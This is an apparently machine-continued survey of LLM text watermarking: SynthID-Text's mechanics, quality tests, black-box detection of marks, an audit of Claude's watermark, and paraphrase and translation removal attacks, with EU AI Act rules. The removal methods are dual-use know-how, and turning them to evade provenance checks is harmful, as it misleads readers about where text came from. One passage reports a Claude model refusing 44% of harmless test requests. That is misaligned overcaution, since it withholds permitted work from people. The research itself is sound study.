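### Which invisibility claims have proofs

| Scheme | Proved | Only tested |
|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | Preserves the odds only if all regions are equally likely | Perplexity of 10.20, compared with 10.02 unmarked |
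| PMark, online | Preserves the odds of a single response, averaged over keys | Effect on text quality under a fixed key |
| PMark, offline | With one direction and a 55/45 split, shifts a sentence's distribution by a total variation distance of 0.05 | Distortion with four directions, judged by perplexity |
| PASA | Preserves the odds of each token, averaged over keys | Perplexity of 11.4, compared with 12.4 unmarked |
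| DEW | No such guarantee, since it changes the odds | At λ = 2.5, GPT-4o-mini preferred unmarked text by a net 11 per cent of comparisons |

None of these schemes is provably undetectable. PMark uses the same key bits at the same position in every response, so repeated answers to one prompt would all begin with sentences from roughly the same sixteenth of the model's usual range. An observer who can query the original model could notice that the watermarked answers vary less. PASA derives its keyed numbers from the clusters of the previous three tokens. Four clusters allow only 64 combinations, so the numbers soon repeat, and the guarantee for each token doesn't extend to a whole response.

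Fresh key bits would have to come from something that differs between responses but survives paraphrasing. Huo and colleagues leave this problem open and mention pseudorandom codes as a possible direction. But the known codes need thousands of bits, and PMark's four splits per sentence supply only 48 in a 12-sentence text.

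## What tests on real models and deployed systems show

The theorems in the earlier sections apply to schemes whose details are public, but operators of deployed systems keep some details secret. Outsiders therefore either test a published scheme on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or send prompts to a deployed system and analyse its answers.

Until recently, there was little to test. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote *Position*, a paper on why companies hesitated to adopt watermarks, the only deployed text watermark was SynthID-Text in Google's Gemini apps. In December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models whose text is marked worldwide. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature or similar settings. OpenAI began marking text in October 2026 with its own scheme, textGrain.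 *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the mark applies to eligible users in the European Union and that customers of OpenAI's programming interface (API) can opt in worldwide. Google's coverage has been harder to establish. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a respondent corrected an earlier answer and confirmed that text from the Gemini API is also marked.

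### The full SynthID-Text tournament

SynthID-Text has the longest public record. The first section described a tournament with one round, in which the token with the higher keyed bit beats the other candidate. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) generally uses 30 rounds, with new keyed bits for each round and a window of four preceding tokens. The winners of each round meet in the next until one token remains. Running all 30 rounds directly would require about a billion candidates, so the software can instead calculate how each round changes the token probabilities.

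Suppose token A has a probability of 0.7 and token B has 0.3. If the first keyed bit is 1 for A and 0 for B, B wins only when both candidates are B, so A's probability rises to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the bits are reversed, A wins only when both candidates are A, so its probability falls to 0.7² = 0.49. If the bits are equal, nothing changes. The first two cases each occur a quarter of the time and the third half the time, so A's average probability is still 0.7.

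The second round starts from the probabilities the first one produced. These are more lopsided on average, which leaves less randomness for the second round. The chosen token's bit is 1 with a probability of 60.5 per cent in the first round and 59.4 per cent in the second. The detector averages the keyed bits over all rounds and tokens.

When each match has two candidates, every token keeps its original probability, averaged over keys. The operator can strengthen the watermark by having three or more candidates in each match, but this changes the probabilities. With three, token A's average probability after one round would fall from 70 to about 68 per cent.

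Google deployed the version with two candidates. It leaves a window unmarked if it has already appeared in the same response, but not if it has appeared only in earlier responses. Dathathri and colleagues accept somewhat less variety between responses to make the mark easier to detect. The 30 rounds increased generation time by 0.57 per cent on Gemma 7B, a small open model.

### Effects on quality

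Google tested the mark on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. The share of user ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01 per cent higher for the marked model, and the share that were thumbs-down was 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, people compared marked and unmarked Gemma 7B answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

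In theory, there should be no difference on average over keys. A live service uses particular keys, so the experiment also tested a case that the theorem doesn't cover. But people who rate one answer at a time can't notice that answers to the same prompt have become more alike. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) also point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran the experiment itself and published only the totals.

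Researchers tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, using the setting that preserves the model's token probabilities. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a marked and an unmarked answer from the same random seed, then a second unmarked answer from a different seed. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much ordinary answers differ. They repeated the procedure on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

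| Measurement | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
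| AUROC on code (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates are for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than a change of seed, and a language model judge rated most pairs as ties. On code, Llama lost 3.1 percentage points, more than sampling error is likely to explain. This loss doesn't contradict the theory, because a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities when averaged across keys can still lower performance under one key.

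Detection on code was close to guessing. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell them apart. Most of the programs were also short.

The prose results are weaker than theory allows. By the bound in the section on detection, catching 59 per cent of texts at this false positive rate requires at least 3 bits of entropy in the text. Over 400 tokens, that is less than 0.01 bits per token, and ordinary prose has far more. The detector in this test averaged the keyed bits, so it probably failed to use most of the evidence. Dathathri and colleagues found that some other ways of scoring the same bits detect more watermarked texts, and the open-source release includes a trained detector that Nemecek and colleagues did not use.

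None of these measurements covers the settings that Anthropic or Google use. Anthropic reports that internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but gives no figures. Nemecek and colleagues argue that providers could easily settle the question by releasing matched outputs with and without the watermark.

### Finding a mark with queries alone

Asking readers to tell marked from unmarked answers is a much weaker test of invisibility than trying to find the mark by sending thousands of chosen prompts. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich developed three tests of the second kind in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. The tester sees only the text of the answers and needs neither the key nor an unmarked copy of the model.

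The first test checks for green lists. Its prompts instruct the model to repeat a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3 3" and finish it with one of four fruits. Ten openings and nine digits give 90 prompts, each sent about 100 times. If the last few tokens determine the green list, each digit will make certain fruits more likely, whatever the opening. An unmarked model may also choose some fruits more often than others, but this bias shouldn't depend much on the digit.

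The second test is for schemes that take their keyed numbers from a fixed list and start each response at a random point in it. With 256 possible starting points, a prompt has at most 256 different answers, so about 251 of 1,000 answers would be distinct. A list of 2,048 numbers would raise that to only about 791. An unmarked model asked to begin a story would almost never give the same 50-token opening twice.

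The third test is for schemes that cache the contexts they have used and leave repeated ones unmarked. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose between two fruits, first with a context already in the cache and then with the cache cleared before each query. If the proportions of each fruit chosen differ between the two conditions, the cache has exposed the model's unmarked odds.

| Test | Queries | Estimated cost at GPT-4o prices | Guarantee that the scheme lacks |
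|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | About 9,000 | Under $3 | Unchanged odds for each token |
| Fixed list of keyed numbers | 1,000 | Under $0.30 | Unchanged odds for sets of responses |
| Cache of used contexts | 150 | Under $0.10 | Unchanged odds after the cache is cleared |

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each test gave a median p-value below 0.05 when the model carried the kind of watermark it was designed to detect, except for two green-list settings on Qwen2-7B. No test gave a median below 0.05 for an unmarked model or another kind of watermark. Choosing at random among three keys did not hide a green-list watermark.

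The green-list test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, with a median p-value across 100 runs that rounded to zero. The test worked only when the string of digits was exactly as long as the scheme's window. With a window of four tokens and a string of five 3s, the same window occurs twice, and SynthID-Text leaves the second occurrence unmarked.

This result is compatible with SynthID-Text's guarantee. The scheme preserves the probability of a single response averaged over keys, while the test measures probabilities under one key across thousands of responses. Only undetectability, the strictest of the four levels, would rule out such a test.

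The tests found no watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, with p-values between 0.135 and 0.998. None of the companies had said these models were watermarked, so the results gave no evidence that the tests would work on a watermarked commercial model.

### An audit of Claude

In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the green-list test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. He tried ten configurations and detected no watermark. He could automate the test because Anthropic had announced a watermark that also covers answers from the API. Google's Gemini apps had carried a watermark since 2024, but testing them would have meant collecting thousands of answers by hand.

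He showed how this can happen by changing one detail of SynthID-Text on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The standard version starts each response with an empty record of used windows, while his variant also counts the windows in the prompt as used. The test has the model copy a sentence from the prompt and then measures the next word, which the variant leaves unmarked. The test detected the standard version with a p-value of 0.0005 but missed the variant, although the variant marks ordinary text as usual. More queries would not help, because the measured word carries no signal. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way.

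Weak watermarks can also go undetected. The test mostly failed to detect a version of SynthID-Text with one tournament round, even with 1,000 answers per prompt, but it detected a two-round version every time with only ten.

Desyatirikov then designed a prompt that makes the model write the context itself. He gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces, followed by one of four fruits. He used nine versions of the number, which differed only in the last digit. For each last digit, he calculated how often the model chose its most common fruit, averaged over the openings, and then took the difference between the highest and lowest averages. He repeated the measurement in November, after Anthropic had listed two older models as watermarked.

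| Model | Difference before marking (percentage points) | Difference when listed as marked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | 48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | – | 39 |

The result for Fable was formally inconclusive because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused more often for some last digits than others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. The size of the difference is also weak evidence by itself, since an unmarked Qwen3-8B produced a 59-point difference with the same kind of prompt.

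The change in Sonnet 5 between September and November is better evidence. The prompts were identical, the model refused none of them, and the digits that favoured each fruit were largely the same as for Fable. A shared key would explain this match, but a preference specific to one model would not. The Haiku 4.5 result remains unexplained. Anthropic warns that its mark may be unreliable at non-default settings, but Desyatirikov used the defaults. Only Anthropic's detector could show whether the responses carry a mark.

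If the pattern does come from the watermark, Claude's watermark is detectable in the cryptographic sense. It could still be invisible to readers and leave the probability of each response unchanged when averaged over keys, as the SynthID-Text method is designed to do. The audit required thousands of specially designed prompts and does not provide a way to recognise an ordinary Claude essay.

### Paraphrase, translation and mixing

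In 2023, most robustness tests involved one scheme and a few attacks, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first paper. In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built WaterPark, a common platform that now includes 12 schemes and 12 attacks. Their main comparison uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write conclusions for academic papers.

The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. DIPPER is a paraphrasing model from 2023, used here at a lighter (20) and a stronger (40) setting. For the translation test, another model translated each text into French and back. In the last two columns, one marked passage makes up a tenth or a quarter of an otherwise human-written text. The published results table does not give the texts' length.

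| Scheme | Unedited | DIPPER, 20 | DIPPER, 40 | French and back | One tenth marked | One quarter marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's green list | 99.3 | 66.7 | 48.5 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.7 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| Kuditipudi's fixed list of keyed numbers | 99.9 | 90.5 | 73.8 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 93.2 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 99.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 86.4 | 94.6 |
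| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 65.4 | 49.8 | 23.2 | 3.9 | 82.9 |
| SIR (based on meaning) | 97.8 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |

Unigram and Kuditipudi's scheme do best against DIPPER. Neither derives its keyed numbers from the preceding tokens, so changing one word doesn't disrupt the scores of the next few. Both are also easier to expose, Unigram through word counts and Kuditipudi's scheme through repeated answers.

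Mixing marked text with human writing has the same quadratic effect as editing on how much text is needed for detection. A detector that averages scores over the whole text needs about 100 times as much text if one tenth of it is marked, and 16 times as much if one quarter is. This fits the sharp drop for the green list and SynthID-Text between the last two columns.

Aaronson's scheme did far better than SynthID-Text when only a tenth of the text was watermarked. Liang and colleagues attribute its advantage to a stronger signal in each token. But Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text more detectable than Aaronson's scheme on unedited text when both used the same hashing and handled repeated windows the same way. Different settings may therefore explain part of the gap on partly watermarked text.

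Some of the numbers look unreliable. Unigram's detector caught more texts when one tenth of the text was marked than when one quarter was, which is hard to explain except by chance. Several of the green-list rates, including 83.3, 66.7 and 22.2 per cent, are multiples of one eighteenth, so the samples may have been small. Liang and colleagues say Kuditipudi's scheme is more vulnerable to translation than to DIPPER, but their table shows the opposite.

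Newer paraphrasers can remove more of the signal than DIPPER. In the previous section's tests, GPT-3.5 erased far more SynthID-Text marks, and GPT-4o-mini far more green-list marks, than DIPPER did here. Those tests used different models and texts, but DIPPER results alone would overstate how well these marks survive rewriting today.

A high detection rate in such a benchmark applies to one attack at one setting, whereas the guarantees for edit-robust codes cover every possible edit within a stated limit. The attackers in WaterPark can't query the detector, and most of their edits are a single pass over the text. The removal theorem uses a different attack, a random walk that keeps editing the text until the mark is gone.

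Benchmarks also provide little evidence about text that a person wrote and a model then edited. The usual false positive rate applies only to text with no mark at all, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts. A detector can return no verdict in borderline cases. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) describes SynthID-Text's three possible results as watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain. Dathathri and colleagues show that abstaining on unclear texts can keep error rates low among the rest, but a teacher or court may then get no answer.

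### How much entropy current models have

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to have less entropy in their next-token predictions, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. Text from the leading systems may therefore be harder to watermark than text from the models in the benchmarks.

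Even a moderate difference in predictability could matter. Suppose a detector averages the keyed bits from a one-round tournament. If the odds in a typical choice between two tokens change from 70–30 to 90–10, the excess of ones over half falls from 10.5 to 4.5 percentage points, and the detector needs about 5.4 times as much text.

Desyatirikov's audit contains one of the few measurements from a leading system. When he asked Fable 5.1 to pick one of four words at random, the entropy of its choice ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 bits, about the same as a choice between two words with odds between 85/15 and 63/37. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits. A local model with a nine-round version of SynthID-Text gave a detectable signal 93 per cent of the time at only 0.26 bits, so the low entropy does not explain why the first tests found nothing.

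This measurement doesn't give the entropy of ordinary prose, where most tokens are much more predictable than a random choice of fruit, while some have dozens of plausible alternatives. The whole-text figures cited earlier, such as roughly 2.4 bits per token for Llama3-8B, come from small models, so applying them to Fable, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would be a guess.

Tests of the same scheme on small models give very different results. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Huo and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both detected 99.8 per cent of unedited texts watermarked with SynthID-Text, while Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39 per cent at 200 tokens. The studies used different models, prompts, settings and detectors, so entropy is only one possible reason for the gap. An operator therefore can't tell how well a deployed watermark performs just from knowing which scheme it uses.

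Anthropic says that Claude's mark is sparser in factual passages and code, and does not apply where only one token is right. It does not disclose how much of Claude's output is too predictable to mark. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview, open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes giving researchers access first. With enough access, researchers could measure detection rates at different lengths and after different edits, without estimating the entropy.

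### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act imposes the marking duty that took effect on 2 August 2026, though Anthropic notes that systems launched before that date have a transition period. The act does not prescribe a particular watermark, and the rule on free-form text longer than 200 tokens comes from the voluntary code of practice. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the European Commission finalised the code on 20 July 2026 and that breaching the legal obligations can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. About 190 organisations have signed the code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose decision Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Signatories must also provide a means of detection, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that the code establishes no shared detector or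 common test protocol. Separately, those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that this duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it.
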